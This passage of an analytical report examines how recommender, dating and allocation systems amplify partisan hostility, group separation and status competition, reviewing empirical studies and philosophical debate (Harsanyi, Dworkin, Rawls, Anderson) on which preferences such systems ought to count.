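Some systems simply offer users more of what they seem to want. A social media feed shows people posts like the ones they responded to before, and a dating app introduces them to people like those they have messaged. If users respond to hostility towards an outgroup, or mostly message people of their own race, the system will give them more of the same, even if its designers never decided to favour any group.

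### Ranking by engagement

Large social media platforms mostly choose posts by predicting how users will engage with them, such as by sharing, replying or pausing to read. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten such actions for each tweet, including whether the user would linger on it for at least two minutes. This method treats every action as a request for similar posts, but people also reply to posts that make them angry.

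In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 American users recruited in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The recent tweets depend on whom a user has chosen to follow, so the comparison shows what the algorithm adds to that choice.

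Participants saw hostility from one political side towards the other in about 8.5 percent of the recent tweets and 11.6 percent of those the algorithm selected, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also made participants feel worse about the opposing side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see other tweets like each one, scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The algorithm averaged slightly higher than recency across all tweets (0.53 against 0.51) but lower for political tweets (0.47 against 0.52). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, yet participants wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen anyway. They did still want political tweets like the algorithm's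 on average, since 0.47 is well above zero.

People's preference for their own side appears in what they say they want as well as in what they click on, so ranking posts by stated preference does not remove it. Milli and colleagues simulated such a ranking by picking the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest out of the roughly twenty collected. These tweets were less angry and less hostile than the ones Twitter's algorithm selected, but nearly all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's algorithm.

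That may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Perhaps many people, on reflection, would reject a preference for their own race but stand by one for their own party.

The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of them. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by picking the less hostile ones instead of picking at random, hostile content fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

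### Changing how much hostility people see

The audit measured participants' feelings immediately after each tweet, when they had just read an insult and were answering a question about the people insulted. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's real feeds for a week and asked about their feelings a day after the week ended. Affective polarisation is dislike of people who support the other party, rather than disagreement with their policies. The researchers measured it with a feeling thermometer that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

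The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, during a presidential campaign. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

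The extension left every participant's feed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91 percent compared with a control group. A separate experiment added hostile posts that matched participants' own politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything" because it was concerned about censorship. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

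After a week, people who saw less hostility felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts with about three years of the rise in partisan dislike in the United States, which makes them sound larger than a change of about two points. Both intervals also come close to zero. The main strength of the evidence is that two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

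Removing nearly all hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, even though it changed exposure far more. Chance could explain this, since both estimates are imprecise. The two changes also differed in kind, because the added posts always agreed with the participant's politics, while the posts the extension pushed down could come from either side.

Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but among political posts they did not engage more with the hostile ones. An engagement algorithm could therefore increase hostility merely by showing more politics, which complicates the usual explanation that platforms promote hostility because users respond to it. Cutting hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people opened X, shared posts or marked them as favourites. However, sharing fell from 0.74 to 0.46 percent of posts, so a larger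 study might detect a drop in engagement.

### Studies that found no change in polarisation

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for some users. Those users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid 4,965 users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off significantly changed users' feelings towards the two parties.

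| | What changed | When people answered | Feelings towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Tweets chosen by the algorithm or by date | After each tweet | 0.17 standard deviations worse with the algorithm |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Position of hostile posts | The day after a week of changes | 2.1 points warmer with fewer, 2.5 cooler with more |
| Meta experiment | Algorithmic or chronological feed | After up to three months | No detectable change |
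| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed | After about seven weeks | No detectable change |

These results can all be true. Switching to a chronological feed changes everything a person sees, including sport and friends' news, but leaves many hostile posts in place. At the rates in the Twitter audit, the switch would remove about three hostile tweets from every hundred tweets shown, or about a quarter of the hostile ones. If removing nearly all hostile posts moves feelings by only two points, removing a quarter would probably move them by too little for an experiment to detect.

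Another explanation is that effects fade, or that people get used to what they see. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change they found lasted beyond the following day. A third explanation is that an algorithm has already had its effect by the time anyone turns it off. This could explain why Meta's users didn't change, but not the result on X, where turning the algorithm on didn't affect polarisation either.

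In the experiment on X, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one did move towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. So an algorithm can change what people think about political issues without detectably changing how much they dislike the other party. A system's builders would miss that change if they monitored only hostility between groups.

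None of these experiments measures what happens when everyone's feed changes at once, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change what gets posted. If hostile posts reach more readers, politicians and commentators have a reason to write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too.

### Matching people by group

A feed that serves group preferences affects what its users read, whereas a matching platform also affects the people its users pass over. In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) examined 25 of the highest-earning dating apps. Nineteen asked users for their race or ethnicity, and 17 let users filter other people by it. A user who sets such a filter never sees the people it excludes, and those people never learn that they were filtered out.

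An app without a filter can produce the same separation by learning from behaviour. Suppose users message 11 percent of the profiles they see from their own ethnic group and 10 percent of the others. If the app has no other information and shows the profiles most likely to get a message, it will show only profiles from the user's own group. A preference of one percentage point then has the same effect as a refusal to meet anyone else. Real apps know more about each profile, so the separation would be less complete. Ranking still exaggerates a small average difference, because the top places go to profiles even slightly more likely to get a message.

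In 2016, some users of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel found that it mainly introduced them to people of their own ethnicity, even though they had told it they had no preference. The company explained that users who said this still tended to choose people of their own ethnicity. That may well have been true, but the app gave more weight to this pattern than to what users had said, and some of them might have wanted to change the pattern.

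The dating app Grindr announced in 2020 that it would remove its ethnicity filter. The company does not appear to have published data on how this changed whom users contacted, so its effect is hard to judge. Removing a filter also doesn't change any ranking learned from past messages. And while filters can be used to exclude ethnic minorities, some members of those minorities use them to find one another.

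Airbnb lets hosts choose among the people who ask to rent their homes, and an experiment there measured how much harder this makes it for Black guests to get a room. In 2015 the economists Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent requests to about 6,400 hosts in five American cities from guest accounts that were identical except for the names. Hosts accepted about 50 percent of requests from guests with distinctively white names and about 42 percent from guests with distinctively Black names. At those rates, a Black guest needs about 2.4 requests on average to get a room, compared with 2 for a white guest.

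The gap was largest among hosts who had never had a Black guest, so the 8-point average again combines people who discriminate with people who don't. Airbnb displayed names and photographs and let hosts decide. That was enough for some hosts' preferences to determine where other people could stay, without Airbnb's software having to learn anything about race.

Airbnb responded by encouraging hosts to accept bookings automatically and, from 2018, by hiding guests' photographs until the host had accepted. In 2022 the company reported that, in the previous year, guests whom others would perceive as white had succeeded in about 94 percent of their booking attempts, compared with about 91 percent for guests perceived as Black. This 3-point gap isn't directly comparable to the 8-point gap in the experiment, which used new accounts with no reviews, while many real guests have reviews that reassure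 a host. Hosts could also still see names, which had been enough to produce the original gap.

### When everyone's assistant competes

Many people would criticise the preferences behind hostile posts and ethnicity filters, but a system can also cause harm by serving a preference that nobody objects to, such as Ana's wish to get a job that Ben has also applied for. Suppose they are equally good candidates and the job is worth 30 to either of them. Each has an AI assistant that can put extra effort into the application, which uses up 10 in fees and in time spent on interviews and revisions. If only one assistant does this, its client gets the job. If both or neither do, each client has an even chance, which is worth 15. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

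| | Ben's assistant does nothing extra | Ben's assistant makes the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant does nothing extra | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
| Ana's assistant makes the effort | 20, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Ben's assistant does nothing extra, Ana's assistant can raise her payoff from 15 to 20 by making the effort. If Ben's assistant makes the effort, Ana's can raise her payoff from 0 to 5 by doing the same. The effort therefore adds 5 to Ana's payoff whatever Ben's assistant does, and the same holds for Ben. So both assistants make the effort, and each client ends up with 5 instead of the 15 they would have had if neither assistant had made it.

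The loss arises because the job is a positional good. Effort can change who gets it but can't create a second one, so the two assistants together spend 20 and leave the odds unchanged. With a third equal applicant, each would have a one in three chance of the job, worth 10, and would spend all 10 on the effort. Both assistants understood their clients and did as they were asked. A more accurate model of Ana's preferences would not help, since she does want the job and does gain from the effort. Her assistant can't fix the problem by holding back either, because she would then get nothing.

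The extra effort sometimes benefits others, although the game assumes it never does. If an assistant spends it teaching Ana to use new software, she will be better at the job. Employers can also learn who is keen and capable from applications that took effort to write, which helps them choose.

AI may also make the effort much easier. If the effort subtracts 1 instead of 10 from each client's payoff, both assistants still make it, but each client ends up with 14 instead of 5. Applicants waste far less effort, at least until they use what they save to apply for many more jobs. But the employer now receives polished letters from everyone and learns little from them.

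Recent studies of freelance work support parts of this account. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when an online labour platform gave freelancers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters fit the job descriptions more closely and raised the rate at which employers replied, so each freelancer had an incentive to use it. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between a letter's fit and the chance of a reply fell by 51 percent, and employers relied more on freelancers' work histories instead.

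Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found a similar change on Freelancer.com. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for freelancers who sent tailored applications, and afterwards they were not. Using a model fitted to the earlier data, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

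These last figures come from a simulation, and neither study measured whether freelancers as a whole became worse off. But the evidence shows an advantage that shrinks as others acquire it. It also shows a harm that isn't in the game, to employers and to good applicants who used to stand out. Developers could miss all of this if they evaluated an assistant by comparing clients who had it with applicants who didn't, because that test measures the 20 that one client gets when nobody else has an assistant, not the 5 that everyone gets later.

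### When a prediction helps to make itself true

A system that serves a preference also influences the data it learns from next. Suppose a platform finds that a user clicks on 12 percent of the hostile political posts she sees and 10 percent of the civil ones, so it shows her 900 hostile posts and 100 civil ones. If her habits don't change, she clicks on 108 hostile posts and 10 civil ones. Because 92 percent of her clicks went to hostile posts, a developer who looks only at clicks may conclude that she wants little else. The developer can avoid this mistake by dividing clicks by views, which recovers the original 12 and 10 percent.

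But that correction fails when the system has stopped showing something. A dating app that never introduces a user to people outside her ethnic group collects no evidence about whether she would like them, so its prediction is never tested. The correction also fails if the system has changed the user. If a month of hostile posts raises a user's click rate on them from 12 to 15 percent, the new figure accurately describes what she now does, but the record doesn't show whether the platform caused the change.

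Gauthier and colleagues found direct evidence of a lasting change in what people choose to see. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Among users who started on the algorithm, the figures were almost the same, at 10.0 percent for those who turned it off and 9.8 percent for those who kept it. People seem to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them and keep following them after it is turned off. A chronological feed would then keep showing posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced, while appearing to reflect the user's independent choices.

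This also means that the Twitter audit may understate the algorithm's influence, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because its comparison set came from accounts that the algorithm may have helped people find. The evidence from X is limited too, because the algorithm was the default. The quarter of users who began on the chronological feed were therefore an unusual group, and they may have responded differently for other reasons.

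The full cycle has not been proven for hostility between parties. It requires that hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, and that colder people then engage more with hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people slightly colder after one week, but did not test whether colder people engage more with such posts. The seven-week experiment on X found no growth in hostility, so if the cycle exists, it is probably weak or slow.

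### A formal account of changing preferences

The utility functions in this report so far treat a person's concern for rank or group as fixed while a system learns it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make preferences part of what the system changes. They describe each step of an interaction with five quantities:

- xₜ is the state of the world at time t
- θₜ is the person's preferences, including immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values
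- bₜ is what the person believes about the world
- aₜ is what the AI system does
- mₜ is how the system presents information and choices, which its designers decide.

The next state depends on all five:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from a probability distribution, since nobody can predict exactly how a person will react. An ordinary preference model assumes that θ stays the same whatever the system does.

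Ana's job choice shows the difference this can make. Let θ be the combined strength of her envy and pride, E + P, and suppose it starts at 0.15. The first job, where she is 20 ahead of her colleagues, scores 90 + 20θ = 93. The second, where she is 30 behind, scores 100 − 30θ = 95.5, so she prefers the second. A careers app then starts sending her a weekly comparison of her pay with other people's, because she tends to open such messages. Suppose each message raises θ by 0.02. After three weeks θ is 0.21, the first job scores 94.2 and the second 93.7, and she takes the first. The app's developers can then cite her decision as proof that she cared about rank all along.

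Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should improve people's lives only within certain constraints. The one that bears most directly on this example is bounded influence, which compares a person's expected preferences under the system, π, with those under a baseline, π₀, such as no intervention:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

Here d is a measure of distance and E now stands for an expected value. The constraint limits both Δ at any one time and its sum over the whole period. If Ana's concern for rank would have stayed at 0.15 without the app, Δ is 0.02 after the first week, 0.04 after the second and 0.06 after the third, for a total of 0.12. With limits of 0.05 at any one time and 0.10 in total, the app would break both in the third week, the same week it changed her choice of job.

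Kanwal and Tran present the limit on Δ(t) as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person has moved from the baseline by time t, not how far she moved in the latest step. A system could shift Ana by 0.05 in a single day without exceeding the limit, while a change of 0.001 a day would eventually exceed it. A limit on speed would apply to the difference between Δ(t) and Δ(t − 1).

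Comparing expected values is a more serious problem for group preferences. Suppose a feed is equally likely to make a person 10 points warmer or 10 points colder towards the other party. If θ is that person's warmth, its expected value stays the same and Δ is zero. Across a million users, the feed would split the population into two camps and still count as having no influence. Comparing the full distributions of outcomes would reveal the split.

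Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that people approve of what happened when they look back on it. Kanwal and Tran judge this by the person's preferences at the end of the period, but the system may have produced those preferences. By the third week Ana would approve of taking the first job, because her concern for rank had grown enough to make it the better choice. So later approval can't replace a limit on influence. A further constraint requires that a system not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. The app would violate this constraint if it compared Ana only with unusually well-paid people and left her thinking that she earned less than most.

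The proposal contains no experiments, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how strict the limits should be and which baseline to use. A developer would have to estimate θ from behaviour, even though envy and malice can't be told apart that way, and then estimate what θ would have been without the system. Randomly withholding the system from some users could help with the second estimate. But the experiment on X suggests that the comparison group should be people who have never used the system, because turning an algorithm off doesn't undo the choices people made while it was on.

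Two of the remaining gaps matter particularly for preferences about groups and rank. The formula describes one person, but these preferences change through contact with other people, and Kanwal and Tran say the problem becomes harder when many people influence one another. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already involve discrimination. A dating app that learned its users' racial preferences and preserved them would fully satisfy the limit on influence, as would a rental platform that left hosts' preferences alone while hosts kept turning some guests away. Whether a system should count such preferences at all is a moral question, separate from how much the system may influence them.

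## Which of these preferences should a system count?

An assistant that works for one person can usually help her get what she wants. A system that sets salaries, divides a budget or answers millions of people has to weigh many people's preferences against each other, and some people prefer that others have less. Its designers can count every preference, leave some out, or have the system follow something other than preferences.

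### The case for counting everything

Designers who leave out envy are deciding for other people, without being asked, which wants are respectable. This would violate preference autonomy, a principle the economist John Harsanyi set out in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). The principle makes a person's own wants the ultimate test of what is good or bad for that person. Because people can be mistaken, Harsanyi counts their "true preferences", the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state to choose. A wish formed in anger would fail this test. Ana's concern for rank might pass it, since she could know everything about both firms and still prefer the first.

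Harsanyi also proved a theorem that alignment researchers use to justify adding preferences up. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its conditions. Every person, and the AI system too, must have preferences consistent enough for expected utility theory, and the people must share the same beliefs about the world. The system must also prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function then has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

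U = a₁·U₁ + a₂·U₂ + … + aₙ·Uₙ

The theorem does not specify the weights a₁ to aₙ. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because a fair judge would choose as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. The theorem also allows individual utilities to include envy and malice.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was willing to count malicious preferences. He imagined a universe with only one inhabitant, who falsely believes that others are in torment and enjoys the thought. Smart thought this universe better than an empty one, because the inhabitant is happy and nobody suffers. On his view, malice is bad only because of the harm it leads to, and the victims' own preferences already count against that harm.

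Adding up everyone's gains and losses works well enough for one tormentor and one victim, since the victim usually loses more than the tormentor gains. It works badly for a crowd, because many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss. If 10,000 users each gain 0.01 from a joke and its target loses 50, the total gain is 100, so the sum favours telling the joke. This will happen often with a chatbot that has millions of users.

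### What a sum does with status

Adding up preferences about rank has a less obvious effect. Let wᵢ be the intrinsic well-being of person i, let w̄ be the average for the group, and let sᵢ be how much that person cares about being above or below the average:

Uᵢ = wᵢ + sᵢ·(wᵢ − w̄)

This is the formula for envy and pride with the group's average in place of one other person. Adding it up over all n people gives:

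ΣUᵢ = Σwᵢ + Σsᵢ·wᵢ − w̄·Σsᵢ

The average w̄ is Σwᵢ/n, so the last term equals s̄·Σwᵢ, where s̄ is the average of the status weights. Collecting the terms for each person gives:

ΣUᵢ = Σ(1 + sᵢ − s̄)·wᵢ

If everyone cares about rank equally, sᵢ equals s̄ and each person's well-being has a weight of 1, so status cancels out as it did for Alice and Bob. Otherwise, people who care about rank more than average get more weight than those who care less.

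Suppose a system divides 300 units of money among Ana, Ben and Cara. Each person's well-being is the natural logarithm of what they receive, so an extra unit helps less the more they already have. The system maximizes the weighted sum of their well-being by dividing the money in proportion to their weights.

| | Status weight | Weight in the sum | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 1.3 | 130 |
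| Ben | 0 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Cara | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90 |

Ana gets 50 more than Ben, although money does as much for his well-being as for hers. Ana's extra weight also applies to goods unrelated to status. If one dose of a medicine would raise Ben's well-being by 10 or Ana's by 7, the system gives it to Ana, because 1.3 × 7 is 9.1 and 0.8 × 10 is 8. Ben would benefit from pretending that his status weight was also 0.5. If the system accepted this, his weight in the sum would rise from 0.8 to 1.13, and Cara's would fall from 0.9 to 0.73.

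Someone who thinks the system should count every preference can answer that it is only responding to how strongly people feel. Harsanyi held that intensely felt desires deserve higher social priority, and suggested that the risks people take can reveal how intense their desires are. His example is someone who risks death to escape a government that has shut him out of university. But that person badly wants an education and gets one, whereas Ana gets the medicine because she would hate to be less healthy than Ben, which seems a poor reason to leave him ill.

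The three weights also depend on a judgement about how to compare different people's utility, which designers can easily overlook. Ana's choices show how she trades her own well-being against other people's, but not how one unit of her utility compares with one of Ben's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any comparison between people needs a further moral justification, and utility theory doesn't supply one. Designers therefore make a moral choice even when they count every preference.

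The result changes again if people mind being behind but don't enjoy being ahead, as the Californian employees seemed to. Envy then no longer cancels out, because the person ahead gets no pleasure to offset it. Suppose six colleagues each lose 0.2 for every unit of pay by which a seventh is ahead of them. If a system takes one unit from the seventh and destroys it, the seventh loses 1 and the other six gain 1.2 in total from reduced envy, so a system that counts every preference would destroy the unit. Many people who favour smaller pay gaps would still object to destroying the money.

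### Leaving out hostile preferences

Harsanyi defended preference autonomy but didn't want to count every true preference. A malicious person may know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want someone to suffer. Harsanyi excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" for a reason that comes from utilitarianism itself. He thought our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help that person hurt another. In his view, a person with hostile feelings still belongs to the moral community, but preferences that come from those feelings shouldn't count.

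If the system leaves out the status terms for Ana, Ben and Cara, each has a weight of 1 and gets 100. Ben also has no reason to exaggerate how much he cares about rank.

One proposal in alignment research applies this kind of exclusion only when a system combines several people's utilities. The system's model of a bigoted person would still include the bigotry, so it could predict that person accurately, but the system would remove that preference before adding the person's utility to other people's. The proposal appeals to game theory as well as morality, but it doesn't specify the game. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* gives a likely reason, which is that spite makes AI agents more willing to choose a damaging conflict over a peaceful settlement.

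Suppose two agents can settle for 5 each, or one of them can start a fight that leaves it with 3 and the other with nothing. An agent that cares only about its own share settles. An agent that loses k for every unit the other receives values the settlement at 5 − 5k and the fight at 3, so it fights if k is more than 0.4. Envy and pride can have the same effect. In the linear formula, an agent values the settlement at 5 and the fight at 3 + 3(E + P), so it fights if E + P is more than two thirds.

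Russell, in *Human Compatible*, is willing to have machines disregard malice but doubts whether they should do the same with envy and pride. His doubt is reasonable, because a person who lost all malice could live much as before, while one who stopped caring about relative standing might see no point in a promotion, a prize or a local derby. Harsanyi himself treats some of these wants as respectable. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he lists social status, success, and other people's love and respect among the things people really want, and he adds that people would not settle for a convincing illusion of them.

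Harsanyi therefore needs to distinguish wanting status from envying those who have it, but he doesn't say how. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we must respect only people's legitimate interests, but regrets that Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy. Even with a clear test, designers would struggle to apply it. Ana, who is envious, and Mara, who is malicious, rank every pair of salaries identically, so a filter that uses only their choices must keep both women's preferences or drop both.

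Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to any filtering of this kind. He considers excluding choices made in rashness or strong excitement inconsistent with the decision theory Harsanyi starts from and potentially hostile to individual liberty. The danger to liberty is real if officials, or a company's software, may overrule people by declaring their choices irrational. But leaving a preference out of a sum doesn't stop anyone from acting on it. Ana can still take the first job for the pleasure of earning more than her colleagues, but she can't expect a system that also serves them to treat her pleasure as a reason to pay them less.

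Another defence of filtering preferences is that people would filter their own if asked. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "laundering preferences". He argues that people have several sets of preferences, and that taking part in a public decision leads them to put forward ones they can defend to others. A council member might privately enjoy seeing a rival district lose its library but would not offer this as a reason to close it. On this view, laundering respects people's own preferences about which of their preferences should count.

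This argument doesn't justify excluding a hostile preference that people are happy to defend. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, attacks on the other political side remained about as common. When everyone in a group shares a prejudice, speaking in public may even strengthen it. To exclude a preference that people endorse, designers need a reason that doesn't depend on those people's own views.

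### External preferences and double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin looked for such a reason in equality. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separated external preferences from personal ones, which are about what the person holding them does or gets. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he argued that people's right to equal consideration requires others to respect their personal preferences but not their external ones, because respecting the external ones would lead to double counting.

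In one of Dworkin's examples, many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count for twice as much as anyone else's. A rule that openly gave Sarah double weight would be unfair, but a system that counts her admirers' wishes gives her extra weight without any such rule. Russell's household robot favoured Alice over Bob in the same way. If many people hold a minority in contempt and want its interests to count for less, a sum that includes this wish will make them count for less.

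The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replies in *Between Utility and Rights*, a 1979 essay that appears in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). He considers another of Dworkin's cases, in which a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire swimmers. Dworkin says that the swimmers then benefit twice, from their own preferences and from their admirers'. Hart answers that each resident has been counted once, and that the town would be failing to count the admirers if it ignored them.

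Hart seems right that ten swimmers and five admirers are fifteen people with one preference each. But his reply doesn't solve the problem with Sarah. Her admirers have a preference about how much other people should count, and a system can't fully satisfy it while treating everyone's interests as equally important.

In their introduction, Sen and Williams suggest a way to give external preferences less weight without ignoring them. Mr A doesn't want to read a book, and he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. The strength of his second wish doesn't make it more important than the first, because what Ms B reads is her own business. On this approach, a desire may be needed for something to matter at all, but the strength of the desire doesn't determine how much it matters. A system could then give full weight to Ana's wish for higher pay and very little to her wish that a colleague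 earn less.

Sen and Williams point out an awkward consequence of using desire to decide whether something has value but not how much. Something a person wants only slightly could be extremely important, then become worthless once the person stops wanting it. They also doubt that value depends on desire at all, since someone living under a severely oppressive government may not have the courage to want freedom. People at the bottom of a long-established hierarchy may likewise have stopped hoping for respect, in which case a system that infers preferences from their choices would detect no demand for it.

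Dworkin's distinction also excludes kind preferences. The retired nurse who votes for better pay for nurses has an external preference, as do parents who want their grown children to be happy. The economist Ng accepts this result and argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether benevolent or malicious. The nurses' own welfare already counts, so the retired nurse's wish isn't needed to protect them. Ng is discussing only concern that doesn't affect one's own welfare. If the retired nurse is miserable when nurses are poor, her misery still counts as part of her own welfare.

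By the same reasoning, the pain of envy would count and an unemotional wish for someone's ruin would not. But the pleasure that 10,000 people took in the demeaning joke would count again. This approach also leaves out anyone whose welfare the system can't observe. Babies, people with advanced dementia and animals don't compare chatbot answers or fill in surveys. Their interests reach a reward model mostly through other people's concern for them, so a system that discards all such concern may lose its only evidence of those interests.

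Finally, many preferences are both personal and external. Dworkin discussed white law students who wanted white classmates. Each student's wish was personal because it concerned their own surroundings, but it also depended on contempt for other people. An ethnicity filter on a dating app can serve the same mixture of preferences, or it can help members of a minority find one another. Dworkin doubted that a political system could separate the two kinds of preference in practice. He instead proposed rights that protect people from decisions likely to rest on contempt, even when the sum of preferences favors those decisions. A designer can similarly forbid a system to use race in hiring decisions without finding out why each manager prefers each candidate.

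### When envy is a complaint about injustice

Harsanyi's list of hostile feelings includes resentment, which John Rawls distinguished from envy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, envious people are hostile to others' greater good even though it takes nothing from them, and would give something up to deprive others of it. Resentful people believe that others have more because of unjust institutions or wrongful conduct, and must be prepared to show that this is so. Unlike envy, resentment therefore needs to be justified by a claim that can be true or false.

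Suppose a woman learns that her male colleagues earn 15 percent more for the same work. She becomes dissatisfied and starts looking for another job, as many low-paid Californian employees did. If the system that sets salaries classes her reaction as envy and ignores it, the firm loses a sign of discrimination. But if the system raises her pay merely because she is upset, it will reward whoever complains most. It should treat her dissatisfaction as a reason to check whether anything about the work explains the gap. If nothing does, the firm owes her the difference however she feels, and it owes the same to an equally underpaid colleague who never looked at what others earn.

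The same confusion arises when people pay to punish someone. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games in which players can spend their own money to destroy another player's, and distinguishes this spite from punishing people who have broken a social norm. Because spiteful players and punishers both pay to make someone else worse off, a model that records only payoffs would give both a negative weight on the other person's income. A system that excluded preferences because of that weight would ignore people who enforce fair rules along with people who enjoy causing losses.

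Rawls also allowed that envy is sometimes excusable. Inequalities can be so large, and people's circumstances so humiliating, that it would be unreasonable to expect them not to feel it. Their envy then reflects an injury to self-respect, which Rawls considered perhaps the most important good a society distributes. This is an objection to excluding all envy, but it doesn't show that a system should satisfy envy by making others poorer. Rawls was concerned with the conditions that cause the injury, and a system can take that injury into account without counting the wish to see others worse off.

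Loyalty to a group raises the problem on a larger scale. The formula for group preferences has one weight, d, on the ingroup's lead over the outgroup, so it counts a poor group's wish to catch up the same as a rich group's wish to stay ahead. Suppose two groups of equal size earn 60 and 100 on average, and d is 0.2 for everyone. A policy that moves 5 from each member of the richer group to a member of the poorer one narrows the gap by 10.

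| | Change in pay | Change from the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the poorer group | +5 | +2 | +7 |
| Member of the richer group | −5 | −2 | −7 |

The wishes cancel, so a system that counts both is indifferent to the policy. If d were 0.4 in the richer group, each of its members would lose 9, and the system would oppose the policy because the richer group cares more about its lead. Rawls also describes this attitude, writing that better-off people may begrudge others the advantages that would bring them up to the same level.

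A designer can distinguish the wish to catch up from the wish to dominate by asking what each group would want once the gap had closed. If both groups earned 80, only the people who wanted to catch up would be content. This is a better test than asking which group is poorer now, because members of a disadvantaged group can also want to dominate. It also doesn't require agreement on who is disadvantaged, which is useful because supporters of rival parties or nations often all believe that they are the ones under threat. However, the test relies on hypothetical answers, and a group that hopes to dominate has an incentive to say that it wants only equality.

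### Standing above others and standing as an equal

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), argues that equality is about how people treat one another more than about how much each person has. In her view, its purpose is to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to each other as equals. She has little sympathy for claims based on envy, because it is hard to see why wanting what someone else has should put that person under an obligation.

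Her view offers a way to divide preferences about standing into claims to be an equal and claims to be superior. Everybody in an office can have their opinions heard, receive a polite answer and get the same pay for the same work, but they can't all be the most important person there. A system can grant everyone's claim to be an equal, but a claim to be superior succeeds only if somebody else has a lower place, so a system that serves everyone has no impartial reason to support it.

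Ana's choice of the first job fits either claim. She may enjoy earning 20 more than her colleagues, or she may fear that people at the second firm, who earn 30 more than she would, will interrupt her in meetings and leave her out of decisions. The second firm can address that fear by giving her a proper say, without anyone else losing pay or rank. If she wants to be ahead, the firm can't satisfy her unless someone else loses one or the other.

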